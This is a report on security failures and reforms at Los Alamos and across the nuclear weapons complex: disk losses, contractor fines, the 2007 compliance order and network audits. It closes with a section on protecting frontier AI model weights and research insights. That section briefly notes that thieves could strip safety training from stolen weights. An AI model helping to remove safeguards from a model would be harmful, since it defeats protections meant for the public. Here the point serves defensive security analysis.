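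| Way of losing a secret | Effect of diskless computing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files to a private disk or memory stick | Stops it, if someone has closed every port | Wen Ho Lee's tape of 1997; the memory stick of 2006 |
| Mislaying a disk | Makes it less likely, since there are fewer disks | The emergency team's hard drives in 2000 |
| Carrying out paper | No direct effect | The 228 sheets of 2006 |
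| Remembering | None | Peter Lee's talks in China in 1985 |
| Typing a secret into an unclassified email | None | Los Alamos staff in 2004 |
| Reading files on the network without a need to know | None, unless managers also limit access | Wen Ho Lee's continued access while under suspicion |
| Copying files from the servers as an administrator | Little, without locks and a second person | A weakness that the Inspector General found in 2006 |

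Paper was the largest of these problems by volume. Los Alamos destroyed more than 3 million pages of old classified documents between 2007 and September 2008, which Anastasio said was nearly 30 per cent of the total. That would leave roughly 7 million pages. The laboratory was also moving its classified printers into fewer places, where staff could monitor the output more closely. This might have made a large print job easier to notice, but the woman who took the papers in 2006 had worked in a secure room with escorts, and nobody noticed her print job.

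Email was harder to control, because a sender could type classified information from memory. In July 2004 the laboratory confirmed that some employees had been sending classified information from unclassified computers for several months. Stockton, who had pushed for diskless computing, said that disciplining people might be the only way to stop this.

Diskless computing was also meant to guard against insiders, but by 2008 Anastasio was more worried about outsiders, who were trying to break into the laboratory's internet-connected systems thousands of times a day. Those systems held no classified files if staff followed the rules, but the laboratory needed them for most of its ordinary business. The laboratory was starting to separate some functions, such as finance and personnel, from the internet.

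Moving the files to servers increased the risk from administrators. A dishonest employee might previously have been able to copy whatever was on one desktop, but an administrator with access to the servers might be able to reach the work of many people. Anastasio's two-person rule and locked cabinets dealt with physical access. He also separated the duties of users, administrators and security officers, so that administrators no longer supervised themselves. Security also depended heavily on how well the laboratory ran the red network, which GAO audited in 2009.

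## Making the laboratory's contractor answer for security

In 1998 DOE had little leverage over the contractors that ran its laboratories, short of ending a contract. By 2007 the government had four ways to hold them accountable, and it had used all four at Los Alamos.

| Lever | Who can use it | How fast it worked | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award fee | The NNSA, which sets goals each year and rates the contractor | After the end of each year | Withheld about $6.6 million for fiscal 2007 over the theft of documents |
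| Civil penalty | DOE's enforcement director proposes it, and the NNSA's administrator decides | 14 months from the police search to a settlement | Collected $2.8 million from the University of California |
| Compliance order | The Energy Secretary | Nine months from the search to the order, which took effect the same day | Ordered 14 actions in July 2007 |
| Replacing the contractor | DOE | About three years from decision to handover | Brought in a consortium in June 2006 |

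### A new contractor with an old member

In 2003 DOE decided to let other organisations compete for the contract to run Los Alamos, which the University of California had held since the 1940s. GAO attributed the decision to broad concerns about management that the university had not adequately addressed. DOE opened the bidding in 2005 and in December chose Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of the university, the construction company Bechtel and two other firms, Washington Group International and BWX Technologies. The consortium took over on 1 June 2006.

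*Opening Statement of Energy Deputy Secretary Sell* (2007) states that DOE wanted stronger leadership at the laboratory. Keeping the university in the consortium probably reassured the scientists, but it weakened the message that a contractor could lose Los Alamos over poor security.

The consortium inherited the laboratory's staff, computers and unfinished work. The woman who took the classified documents had worked in the vault-type room for nine months under the university and three under the consortium.

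The new contract put more money at stake. D'Agostino (2007), in *Security at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, told Congress that the consortium could earn over $70 million a year, most of it at risk. The consortium could also earn extra years on the contract. The NNSA could cancel the whole fee after an event that caused deaths or "grave and irrecoverable harm" to national security. The NNSA would have had trouble using that clause over the theft, since the full damage was unknown.

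D'Agostino also put pressure on the companies behind the consortium. In January 2007 he called its executive committee to Washington to meet Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman, and he asked the chairman of its board to telephone Bodman regularly about progress.

### The power to fine

Congress gave DOE the power to fine contractors for security violations in October 1999, in the same act that created the NNSA. DOE did not propose its *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2002) until April 2002, and the final version (2005) took effect on 25 February 2005. DOE therefore had no procedure for these fines during the 2004 shutdown, and it cut the university's fee instead.

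Under the rule, DOE's enforcement director investigates and sends the contractor a preliminary notice with a proposed fine. The contractor has 30 days to reply, and the final notice is due within 30 days of the reply. The contractor then has another 30 days to accept the fine, ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, or choose to contest the fine in federal court. The current text of the rule is in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

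The NNSA administrator signs the notices for the weapons laboratories because DOE officials may not give orders to NNSA contractors. If the administrator and the enforcement director disagree, the Deputy Energy Secretary can settle the matter.

DOE starts with the maximum fine for the most serious violations, half of that for the middle grade and a tenth for the least serious. It may take off up to half if the contractor found and promptly reported the problem, and up to another half if the contractor fixed it thoroughly, so a contractor that does both may pay nothing. DOE does not accept lack of money as an excuse.

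These discounts reward the contractor for reporting mistakes, but they do not reward its staff, whose fear of punishment worried Baker and Hamilton in 2000. DOE cannot fine individual employees, but the laboratory can dismiss them, so an employee who admits to mislaying a disk may lose their job even if the admission spares the laboratory a fine.

### The fines of July 2007

In July 2007 the NNSA proposed to fine the university $3 million and the consortium $300,000. Government Technology reported that the university's fine was the largest DOE had ever assessed. The NNSA accused the university of five violations. The maximum fine was $100,000 per violation, or $500,000 for all five on a single day, so the agency must have counted some of them over many days.

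The university argued that it was not solely responsible, because the breach had come to light soon after the consortium took over and the woman worked for a subcontractor. According to the Daily Nexus, a University of California student newspaper, DOE answered that the university had left the computer ports open until the end of its tenure and that she had copied the files by then. DOE's policy also normally holds contractors responsible for what subcontractors' employees do.

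The NNSA (2007) issued its final notice on 28 September, and the university chose to go to court. In December the university settled, agreeing to pay $2.8 million, drop its request for judicial review and accept responsibility for the violations (NNSA, 2007).

Sources disagree about the consortium's fine. The Daily Nexus reported that the government dropped it from the final notice, while GAO's *Information Security* (2009) refers to civil penalties against both contractors. The newspaper may have misread a final notice that concerned only the university, but GAO mentioned the fine only in passing.

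The university said it would pay the fine from its revenue from the Los Alamos contract, the Daily Nexus reported. The fine was small compared with what taxpayers had paid for the 2004 shutdown.

In February 2007 DOE also cited the university for operational failings at Los Alamos that would have justified a further $1.1 million fine, according to the Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Los Alamos National Security, LLC* (2007). A law covering the university's old contract still protected it, and the fine was waived.

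### The Compliance Order

Bodman issued his order to the consortium on 12 July 2007. An Energy Secretary can issue such an order when something a contractor did or failed to do put classified information at risk, even if the contractor broke no rule. The contractor has 15 days to appeal, but an appeal does not suspend the order.

The Department of Energy's *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures* (2007) contains 14 actions, grouped here by deadline:

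| Deadline | What the consortium had to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start changing how staff and managers thought about protecting secrets |
| 30 days | Analyse every security fault recorded since 1999; review all known problems and their causes |
| 45 days | Submit a plan for fixing faults promptly and preventing repeats |
| 60 days | Submit a single plan for correcting the most serious problems |
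| 1 August 2007 | Set up a programme to certify vault-type rooms, including searches and escorts |
| 17 and 30 August 2007 | Assess computer security across the laboratory; publish a policy for meeting all the computer-security rules |
| 28 September 2007 | Open the first Super vault-type room |
| 1 November 2007 and 12 February 2008 | Submit two reports by outsiders on whether the actions were complete and effective |
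| 31 March 2008 | Carry out all the NNSA's computer-security policies |
| 30 September and 12 December 2008 | Accredit all unclassified computer systems, then re-accredit the classified ones |
| Every quarter | Report progress to DOE and the NNSA |

Missing any of these deadlines could cost up to $100,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a month's delay on one action could cost as much as the fine proposed for the university.

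The second outside report was due before the last three deadlines for computer security, so its writers could not have confirmed that the work was complete. The report's due date may be an error for February 2009. The NNSA's site office had to ensure that the laboratory satisfied the order, but the office was short of security staff.

The consortium's September 2007 plan listed 27 actions to address seven critical problems. GAO thought most of them were one-off tasks, such as putting reprimands in personnel files or recording that managers had spoken to their staff. By December 2008 the laboratory had nearly finished the work required by the compliance order, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Lab closing out Security Compliance Order* (2008). The last task was to accredit its computer systems, including 14 unclassified ones with more than 20,000 machines. Many of the people working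 nights and weekends on this also ran the laboratory's everyday computing and defended it against attacks.

The laboratory got a great deal of work done in 17 months under the order, probably because the order named the tasks and threatened daily fines for delay. That threat ended once the laboratory finished the work. Managers expected to rely on a new internal system for tracking the laboratory's performance, but an official at the site office told GAO in 2008 that the system might take another three to four years to complete.

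The Department of Energy (DOE) has seldom issued compliance orders. An April 2024 copy of its *Compliance Orders* lists only two. The other went to a contractor at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, in 1999.

### What the fee rewarded

The award fee is the only lever that works every year without a scandal. The NNSA measured part of the laboratory's security performance against specific goals, each with its own price, as GAO set out:

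| Goal | Fee available in fiscal 2007 | Fee available in fiscal 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the milestones in the yearly security plan | About $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| Keep accurate inventories of nuclear material | About $670,000 | Included in the yearly plan |
| Earn good ratings from federal inspectors | About $560,000 | $200,000 |
| Meet the milestones in the computer-security plan | About $270,000 | None listed |
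| Keep a security construction project on schedule | None listed | $400,000 |
| Write a plan for modernising security | None listed | $30,000 |
| Total | Nearly $2.7 million | $1.43 million |

The consortium earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million fee available for fiscal 2007, although police found the stolen documents less than three weeks into that year. The woman who took them had left the laboratory before the year began, so the fee covered the months in which the consortium was repairing the damage.

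The NNSA could also award a second fee of just over $10 million, based on its own judgement of the laboratory's leadership. It had enlarged this fee after the theft, and gave the consortium only 35 per cent of it. The consortium lost about $6.6 million, more than twice what the university paid in its settlement.

GAO's criticism of the fee for fiscal 2008 is stronger. The $30,000 for a modernisation plan was 2 per cent of the $1.43 million, which was less than 3 per cent of the $51.3 million that the consortium could earn for performance that year. The laboratory's security programme had cost $188 million the year before, but that budget paid for guards and alarms while the fee rewarded the companies, so a fairly small fee could still influence managers. However, $30,000 was too little to show that the NNSA cared about the plan, and the site office had not told the laboratory what to put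 in it.

The NNSA offered more than the $30,000 for improvement. GAO also mentioned up to $457,000 in fiscal 2008 for correcting security faults faster. For 2007 the NNSA had offered more than $1 million for making corrections on schedule and almost $600,000 for better self-assessment, but the laboratory missed both targets. The consortium lost only about $300,000 of the $2.7 million, so most of the 2007 money must have come from elsewhere in the fee.

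### Why a laboratory can comply and still be insecure

The yearly security plan included milestones such as submitting documents, training staff, publishing policies and maintaining equipment. A laboratory could meet them all and still leave a USB port open in a vault-type room. A senior NNSA security official told GAO that complying with DOE's requirements did not ensure that the security programme worked.

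Los Alamos kept nuclear weapon parts that would not fit in approved containers in 24 non-standard storage areas, after assessing the risks and getting permission from the NNSA's site office. The site office never raised concerns about these areas in its own surveys, but DOE's independent inspectors questioned both the safeguards and the laboratory's risk assessments in 2003, 2007 and 2008. The NNSA still offered $200,000 of the contractor's 2008 fee for a satisfactory rating from the site office.

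Specific goals let both sides tell whether the laboratory has met them, and the contractor cannot blame a low score on an official's opinion. Written policies also mattered. The laboratory traced 76 per cent of its past information and computer security faults to inadequate policies, procedures or management controls.

The site office told GAO that the two parts of the fee complemented each other, because the NNSA could withhold money for poor leadership even if the laboratory met every specific goal. The NNSA did roughly this in 2007, but only after a theft had embarrassed it in Congress. For 2008, security commitments were one of 20 criteria for the second part of the fee, and the agency had not decided how much weight to give them.

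GAO recommended that the laboratory write a long-term security plan with measurable goals and that the NNSA tie a meaningful amount of money to it. Michael Kane, an NNSA official, replied on 5 June 2008 that GAO had wrongly given the impression that the laboratory was neglecting its remaining problems. He said the laboratory now held fewer classified parts and documents, had fewer vaults and used engineered controls, and that parts storage and internal performance systems were issues for the whole agency. His points about progress were fair, but he did not respond to the criticism of the fee and left the recommendations to a later internal process.

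### Fines and contracts since 2008

The NNSA continued to fine the consortium, but not always quickly. Bradley (2015), in *NNSA Fines LANL for Violations of Classification Policies*, reported a $192,500 fine over a secret item that the laboratory had recorded as shipped to Nevada in 2007. The consortium's employees there noticed inconsistencies in December 2012, and the NNSA sent its decision in July 2015. In 2018 the agency replaced the consortium with another that also included the University of California.

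The maximum fine has risen with inflation to $187,668 per violation per day, but the Department of Energy (DOE) has considered putting an expiry date on the rule on security fines. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, covers this rule and many others. DOE withdrew one version of the measure on 9 July after objections, four days before it would have taken effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). It could still adopt a parallel proposal with the same aim.

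## Checking whether the reforms worked and how long they took

Fees, fines and compliance orders only work if someone can tell how secure a laboratory is. At Los Alamos, DOE's inspectors, the NNSA's local office and GAO's auditors all tried to find out. In 2008 DOE's inspectors reported significant progress, but GAO doubted that the progress would last.

### Inspections, surveys and audits

DOE's Office of Independent Oversight usually inspected Los Alamos every 18 months, and the NNSA's site office was supposed to survey it every year. The inspections and surveys covered much the same subjects, including guards, alarms, clearances, classified documents, nuclear material and computers. Both offices rated each subject green (effective), yellow (needs improvement) or red (significant weakness). GAO counted four complete inspections and seven surveys between fiscal 2000 and 2008, fewer than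 these schedules implied.

A good inspection rating covers only what the inspectors chose to check during the weeks of their visit, such as whether an alarm sounds or a document is where the register lists it. At the end of 1999, DOE's inspectors gave Los Alamos their top grade, and within months two hard drives of weapons data were missing.

GAO answered to Congress, so it had no stake in DOE's reputation, and its specialists tested the laboratory's networks themselves. But its auditors came only occasionally, and they kept the technical details out of their public reports. They made 41 recommendations in a restricted report in 2008 and 21 in a classified one in 2009. Outsiders therefore know what kinds of weakness GAO found, but not how easily someone could have exploited them.

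### Fifty-seven incidents

DOE also kept a database of security incidents. GAO used it to count 57 cases at Los Alamos in which someone compromised, or might have compromised, classified information from October 2002 to June 2007, an average of one a month.

DOE graded incidents on a four-level scale. It put 37 of the 57 in the most serious class because they involved the confirmed or suspected disclosure of weapons data. Another nine involved information classified as secret, and 11 involved information at the lower grade of confidential.

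These grades reflected the kind of information at risk more than what had happened to it. GAO's examples of the most serious incidents include the theft discovered in 2006, but also the nine items that went missing in 2003, which staff had probably destroyed, so the 37 incidents were not necessarily all thefts.

The count also depends on what staff report. A laboratory that encourages people to admit mistakes will record more incidents than one that frightens them, even if the first is more secure. Los Alamos officials said the number of incidents had fallen between fiscal 2006 and June 2007, but GAO thought the period was too short to show a trend. In September 2008 the laboratory's director, Michael Anastasio, told Congress that unauthorised disclosures had fallen by about half in 24 months. A fall is plausible, because the laboratory had far fewer disks to lose, but he did not give the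 underlying counts, and his own staff did the counting.

Los Alamos reported no loss of plutonium or enriched uranium in the same period. But one vault held more than 11,000 containers of nuclear material, and staff had not counted all of them for over a decade. DOE did not require a full count. In another case, staff created a new container and did not record it in time. DOE's Inspector General noted that someone could have diverted the material in it without leaving any record that it had existed. The lack of reported losses was therefore weaker evidence that no material was missing than it appeared to be.

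### Two judgements in 2008

In June 2008 GAO reported that Los Alamos had more than two dozen security projects under way, many of them aimed at problems that inspectors had found, but it doubted that the improvements would last. The year before, the NNSA's own security office had described a pattern in which the laboratory responded to each incident by changing its policies and buying new equipment, security improved, and then another incident followed.

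The laboratory blamed the 2006 theft on poor use of a DOE system for building security into everyday work, which had been department policy since at least 2001. Reviewers criticised the laboratory's assessments of its own security in fiscal 2003 and every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2007 DOE's inspectors found that some of the laboratory's plans for fixing faults lacked the required risk assessments, much as GAO had found in 2003.

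The security benefit of some of the progress was also hard to judge. Los Alamos closed 77 buildings in fiscal 2007 and beat its target for reducing floor space, but only two of them held anything classified. One of the two had six vault-type rooms, and the building that replaced it had 11. Laboratory officials said the new building met more modern security standards.

The site office was too small to check much of this. In October 2007 it had 13 security staff, up from nine in GAO's earlier review. That was one person for each subject it had to assess, and officials said it was enough to cover only 15 per cent of the laboratory's facilities. The number of staff had since fallen, and no money was set aside for training.

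DOE's inspectors finished their own review in September, a week before a House hearing. Anastasio quoted their draft report to the committee as finding "significant progress and success" in dealing with long-standing faults. The inspectors gave five subjects the top rating: security management, guards, security systems, personnel security and classification.

The other two, nuclear material and the protection of classified documents and objects, needed improvement. The low rating for classified material was a large exception, because weak protection of it had led to most of the laboratory's scandals since 1999. Anastasio also listed no rating for computer security. He had reason to quote only the most favorable parts of the draft, but he did report the two lower ratings, and the committee could have checked them with the inspectors.

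GAO testified on the same day, and the full title of its *Nuclear Security* (2008) refers to the laboratory's challenges in sustaining its improvements. Both judgements could be right, because the inspectors saw the laboratory in the summer of 2008, when it was working under an order backed by the threat of daily fines. GAO was asking what would happen after the order ended that December.

Anastasio told the committee that the laboratory now had a long-term security plan, as GAO had recommended. A new board also reviewed each fix before staff could declare it finished, and he said staff had closed 99.6 per cent of their corrective plans on time since the board began work.

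### Foreign scientists on the unclassified network

GAO published its audit of the main unclassified network in the same month. The network had more than 25,000 devices and 13,000 users. Although unclassified, it held export-controlled data, companies' confidential information and personnel records. In 2007 its defences blocked more than 10 million probes a month.

Users needed strong authentication to get in, but once inside they could set up a simple password that gave another way to reach some sensitive information. Some internal services did not encrypt log-ins. The laboratory did not scan its databases for weaknesses, and its plan for recovering from a breakdown was more than four years old.

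In August 2007 the laboratory was behind on 26 of the 63 steps it had set itself to fix faults that DOE had found. A month later only 11 were overdue, but the laboratory had not submitted evidence that the newly completed work was satisfactory.

GAO's figures on foreign access attracted the most concern. In May 2008, 688 foreign nationals from 64 countries could use the network, 301 of them from countries that DOE classed as sensitive. About 150 were Chinese. DOE's sensitive list was broad and also included India, Israel and Taiwan.

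The laboratory's former security chief thought giving foreign nationals any access to the network was a "bad idea". Other officials called their access "a given", because these scientists needed it to do their jobs and the laboratory recruited many of its technical staff from foreign postdoctoral researchers.

DOE's reviewers had found that the laboratory had no procedure for telling its computer security manager which foreign nationals were on the network. The only risk assessment specific to foreign nationals' access considered whether the work would benefit their home countries. Without better information, the laboratory could not justify the access or sensibly restrict it. It had already reduced remote access for people from sensitive countries and was building a separate network for foreign staff, with controls due in early 2009.

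### Fewer disks, weaker passwords

The classified network was the bigger test of the reforms because the laboratory had spent years moving secrets onto it, destroying most of its accountable disks and drives and copying their contents to servers. Officials had told GAO in 2008 that this replaced a physical security risk with a computer security risk. A senior official said the laboratory would minimise the new risk by protecting the network and controlling who could use it.

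GAO checked between November 2008 and July 2009, testing five important systems on a network of more than 3,900 devices and about 3,800 users. It found weaknesses in the controls that the official had relied on:

| Control | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Authentication | Los Alamos did not always manage passwords securely, so an insider might guess a colleague's |
| Access | Users could reach more than their jobs required |
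| Encryption | The laboratory used it, but not always as NNSA policy required |
| Monitoring | Logs recorded successful and failed log-ins but missed some other events |
| Software | Staff had not dealt with some known types of vulnerability |

The laboratory also did not mark the classification of individual documents on the network or keep an inventory of them. Although it had spent years counting disks, it did not know how many secret documents were on its servers or what kinds they were. If someone misused their access, investigators might not be able to tell what that person had read.

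GAO blamed the way the laboratory managed the network. Each division ran its own computers in its own way, and the central computer security group had no power to enforce the rules. System administrators, who had the widest access, did not have to take specialised training. GAO's testers found weaknesses that the laboratory's tests had missed, and staff did not yet have plans to correct 104 weaknesses that their own tests had found.

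Moving the files to the network was probably still an improvement. A misplaced disk could end up with anyone, whereas the network was isolated from outside access, so an attacker would generally need to be an insider. Diskless computers also made it harder to carry files away. The move reduced the number of small losses but made it more important to prevent a rare large one, because a careless password on the network could expose far more secrets than a single disk held.

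### What Los Alamos spent

The laboratory spent about $433 million on the classified network from fiscal 2001 to 2008. Most of this paid for supercomputers that simulate nuclear weapons. About $45 million, or 10 per cent, went to the core security programme, which included security plans, perimeter protection and accreditation. The table is in millions of 2009 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Core security | Expanding the network | Supercomputing | Special projects | Total |
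|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.2 | 0 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 19.7 |
| 2002 | 10.3 | 0 | 51.4 | 2.7 | 64.5 |
| 2003 | 9.0 | 0 | 53.7 | 2.2 | 64.9 |
| 2004 | 5.1 | 0 | 23.5 | 1.6 | 30.2 |
| 2005 | 4.9 | 21.6 | 31.4 | 2.5 | 60.4 |
| 2006 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 48.4 | 2.9 | 68.3 |
| 2007 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 31.9 | 2.9 | 45.6 |
| 2008 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 66.3 | 2.8 | 80.3 |

Spending on core security fell by two-thirds between 2002 and 2006, the year of the theft, while the laboratory was putting more and more classified information on the network. That spending did not include the $51.4 million the laboratory used to protect its unclassified network from 2001 to 2007.

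On 27 September 2006, three weeks before police found the stolen documents, the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned the NNSA that proposed cuts to computer security would create an unacceptable risk. NNSA officials called the directors' claims unsubstantiated. For fiscal 2008, Los Alamos asked for $27 million for security on both networks and received $18 million. The NNSA's chief information officer said the laboratory had not justified its requests for the unclassified network.

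DOE's inspectors partly agreed with the laboratory, reporting in 2007 that the funding was inadequate and that the NNSA had no formal way of matching it to risk. GAO found that the laboratory had prepared its past requests without proper risk assessments and that the NNSA could not produce written guidance on setting priorities.

### How long each reform took

The table gives the main dates for nine reforms. The first date is when someone recommended a change or reported the fault behind it.

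| Reform | First raised | Ordered or approved | Finished | Time taken | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger counterintelligence office | September 1997 | February 1998 | Plan reached the laboratories in March 1999 | 18 months | Inspector General reviewed progress in 1999 |
| Separate nuclear agency | June 1999 | October 1999 | March 2000 | 9 months | GAO found it still had serious problems in 2007 |
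| Fines for security violations | March 1998 | October 1999 | February 2005 | 7 years | DOE used the power at Los Alamos in 2007 |
| Strict tracking of classified disks | 2000 | July 2004 | May 2005 at Los Alamos | 5 years | Inspectors checked sites before they restarted |
| Diskless computers at Los Alamos | August 2000 | May 2004 | 94% of target by September 2008 | 8 years | GAO tested the network behind them in 2008–09 |
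| Closing open computer ports | March 2006 | November 2006 | January 2007 | 10 months | Federal team confirmed it in 2007 |
| Accrediting computer systems | December 2006 | July 2007 | December 2008 | 2 years | GAO still found weaknesses in 2009 |
| Approved storage for weapon parts | Fiscal 2003 | October 2007 | Due July 2009 | About 6 years | Inspectors were still critical in 2008 |
| New accounting system for nuclear material | Fiscal 2002 | January 2008 | Due February 2010 | About 8 years | Not finished when GAO reported in 2008 |

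These figures are favorable to DOE because an interagency board in 1997 traced the counterintelligence problems back at least ten years, and because the finish dates usually rely on officials' statements. The start date for the disk-tracking reform is also approximate, because Los Alamos began bar-coding its most sensitive media in 2000 without waiting for a departmental order.

The National Nuclear Security Administration opened within months but argued with DOE for years about who was in charge. Filling computer ports with glue also took only months, but it did nothing about passwords or excessive access.

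### Why the slow reforms were slow

The diskless project lost almost four years after the NNSA shelved the August 2000 plan, reportedly over worries about morale. After that, progress depended on how quickly the classified network could be expanded. Los Alamos spent $48 million on the expansion from fiscal 2005, mostly from $40 million in special funding from Congress. The $48 million was more than three times what planners in 2000 had expected to spend on the whole weapons complex.

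The fines were delayed mainly because DOE took two and a half years to propose a procedure and almost three more to finish it. Computer security had similar but smaller delays. DOE issued a manual for classified systems in March 2007, but the NNSA did not explain how to apply it until May 2008. For unclassified systems, the laboratory put off updating its network security plan while it waited for the NNSA's instructions.

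Some of the work was difficult. To close its 24 non-standard storage areas for weapon parts, Los Alamos had to destroy the parts, move them or obtain exceptions. It aimed to finish by August 2008. By then it had closed five, and Anastasio had moved the deadline to July 2009. Four areas would stay open because staff processed material there.

The laboratory's own priorities also contributed to the delays. Inspectors had raised the storage problem in 2003, but the project to fix it did not start until after the 2006 theft had led to congressional hearings and closer scrutiny. Replacing the accounting system for nuclear material, which was more than 20 years old and ran on an outdated programming language, waited six years for approval. The replacement would cost only $3 million, less than 2 per cent of the laboratory's annual security spending, so money alone cannot explain the wait.

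Deadlines backed by penalties worked best. Los Alamos finished most of the work required by the 2007 compliance order within 17 months, including accreditation work that inspectors had called seriously deficient. But GAO's tests, which began just as that work was ending, still found the weaknesses described above. A laboratory can complete the tasks in an order and still have weak controls, so the controls need to be tested separately.

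In February 2009 the site office had the equivalent of only two full-time staff to oversee computer security at Los Alamos, which made checking difficult. NNSA officials thought it needed four, while the site office's manager thought two were enough. Nobody had properly studied how many it needed. GAO asked for such a study and, at the NNSA's request, also recommended another review of the laboratory 12 months after the order.

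### The break-in at Y-12

The most embarrassing security failure after these reforms happened at a different site, the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the building and hammered on its wall.

DOE's Inspector General reported that guards inside heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. Cameras had been broken for months, and frequent false alarms had made staff less alert. The activists did not enter the building, but they got through the kind of perimeter that DOE had spent heavily on in the 1980s and that outsiders had generally considered its strength.

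Federal officials at Y-12 knew about the backlog of repairs, but they told the Inspector General that they could no longer step in because the NNSA now relied on contractors to monitor their own performance. In 2008 GAO had warned that the equivalent system at Los Alamos was not mature enough to depend on. At Y-12 the government had reduced its own checking before it knew whether the contractor's checks worked.

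### Computer security since 2022

GAO reviewed computer security across the weapons complex again in *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (September 2022). Auditors looked for six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for security and monitoring systems continuously. They examined office and design computers, the equipment that runs factories, and the digital systems in and around the weapons.

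The NNSA did best on ordinary computers, where it had fully adopted four of the six practices, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. It had no strategy for managing computer risks to the weapons themselves.

Contractors' oversight of their subcontractors' computer security was also weak. NNSA rules required it, but three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts did, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO detects IT-OT cybersecurity loopholes at NNSA*. Sixteen years earlier, a subcontractor's employee had taken secrets home from Los Alamos on a memory stick. The NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

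A follow-up review found slow progress on the newer systems. Edwards (2023) reported in *GAO Assesses NNSA's Efforts to Mitigate Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons IT* that work on factory equipment and weapons systems was still at an early stage. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reported that after several years the agency was still trying to list the systems that might be vulnerable.

In July 2025 hackers broke into some NNSA systems through a flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing software, SharePoint. DOE said the attack had affected very few systems, partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. News reports said the hackers were not known to have taken any classified information. Microsoft linked Chinese state-backed groups to the wider campaign. The NNSA's longstanding practice of keeping its classified networks apart from the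 internet remains one of its most useful precautions, because an attack of this kind should not reach them directly.

### The findings of 2026

In June 2026 DOE's Inspector General published an audit by the accounting firm KPMG of computer security management across the department. The auditors identified eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, according to *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program* (Edwards, 2026). DOE had not fully set up a risk-monitoring programme or a complete inventory of its information systems, and some standard terms for contractors and subcontractors were out of date.

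The audit did not single out the weapons laboratories, and an inventory of systems is different from the inventory of documents that Los Alamos lacked in 2009. But auditors found gaps in monitoring and record-keeping in 2009, 2022 and 2026. This work never ends and rarely attracts attention until something goes missing, which may be why it suffers when budgets or staff are short.

The NNSA's federal workforce also shrank by nearly 12 per cent, from 1,991 employees in late 2024 to 1,755 by early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12% Amid Nuclear Modernization Push*. GAO, which published the figures in October 2026, said the agency had its largest workload since the Cold War, including a $200 billion programme to modernise the nuclear arsenal.

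Civil service cuts more than erased the NNSA's recent hiring gains and reduced its oversight of nuclear material security, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026). The workforce figures cover the whole NNSA, so they do not show how many people still check security at each laboratory. But at Los Alamos in 2007, 13 people could cover only 15 per cent of the facilities, so even a small cut at a site office could leave much of a laboratory unchecked.

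## Whether the reforms transfer to private AI developers

Like the weapons laboratories, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have secrets that foreign governments want badly. Their security advisers often look to the nuclear complex for methods. The laboratories' ways of guarding files would work fairly well at these companies, but their ways of vetting people and punishing carelessness would be harder to copy because they depend on powers that a private employer does not have.

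### What a thief could take

An AI developer's most valuable file holds a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4. Someone who copied the weights would need only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its structure, which they might work out from the file itself. They could also remove the safety training, as Lisa Thiergart wrote in *Security* (2025). Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants American AI companies to be able to adopt the highest level of protection.

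Stolen warhead information is less immediately useful than stolen model weights, which give a thief the finished product. Even with the warhead information, China still needed plutonium, factories and nuclear tests.

Model weights, however, are easier to guard than warhead designs. They take up terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. Peter Lee, by contrast, could memorize the information he gave away.

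An AI company's research insights are more like Lee's secrets. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Some insights fit in a few lines of code. They are also in documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, so a company cannot lock them all in one place. The experts consulted for the study thought that even unskilled attackers had a good chance of getting them from people, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference.

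AI secrets probably lose their value faster than nuclear ones. The W-88 was still America's most advanced warhead at about thirty years old, whereas China's best AI models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A company therefore needs good security before it finishes a model. An AI company that took eight years to complete a reform, as Los Alamos did with diskless computers, would finish long after rivals had caught up with the models it meant to protect.

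### RAND's security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers a company could probably stop. The 2026 study added five matching levels for insights.

| Level | Attackers a company could probably stop | What protecting insights at this level involves |
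|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good industry practice, with little extra burden on staff |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated rooms, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
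| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The measures for SL4, with stricter separation of people and information |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels, saying only that such a system could "plausibly" stop these operations. It also does not say which level a given model needs, because that depends on what the model can do and whether others already have a similar one.

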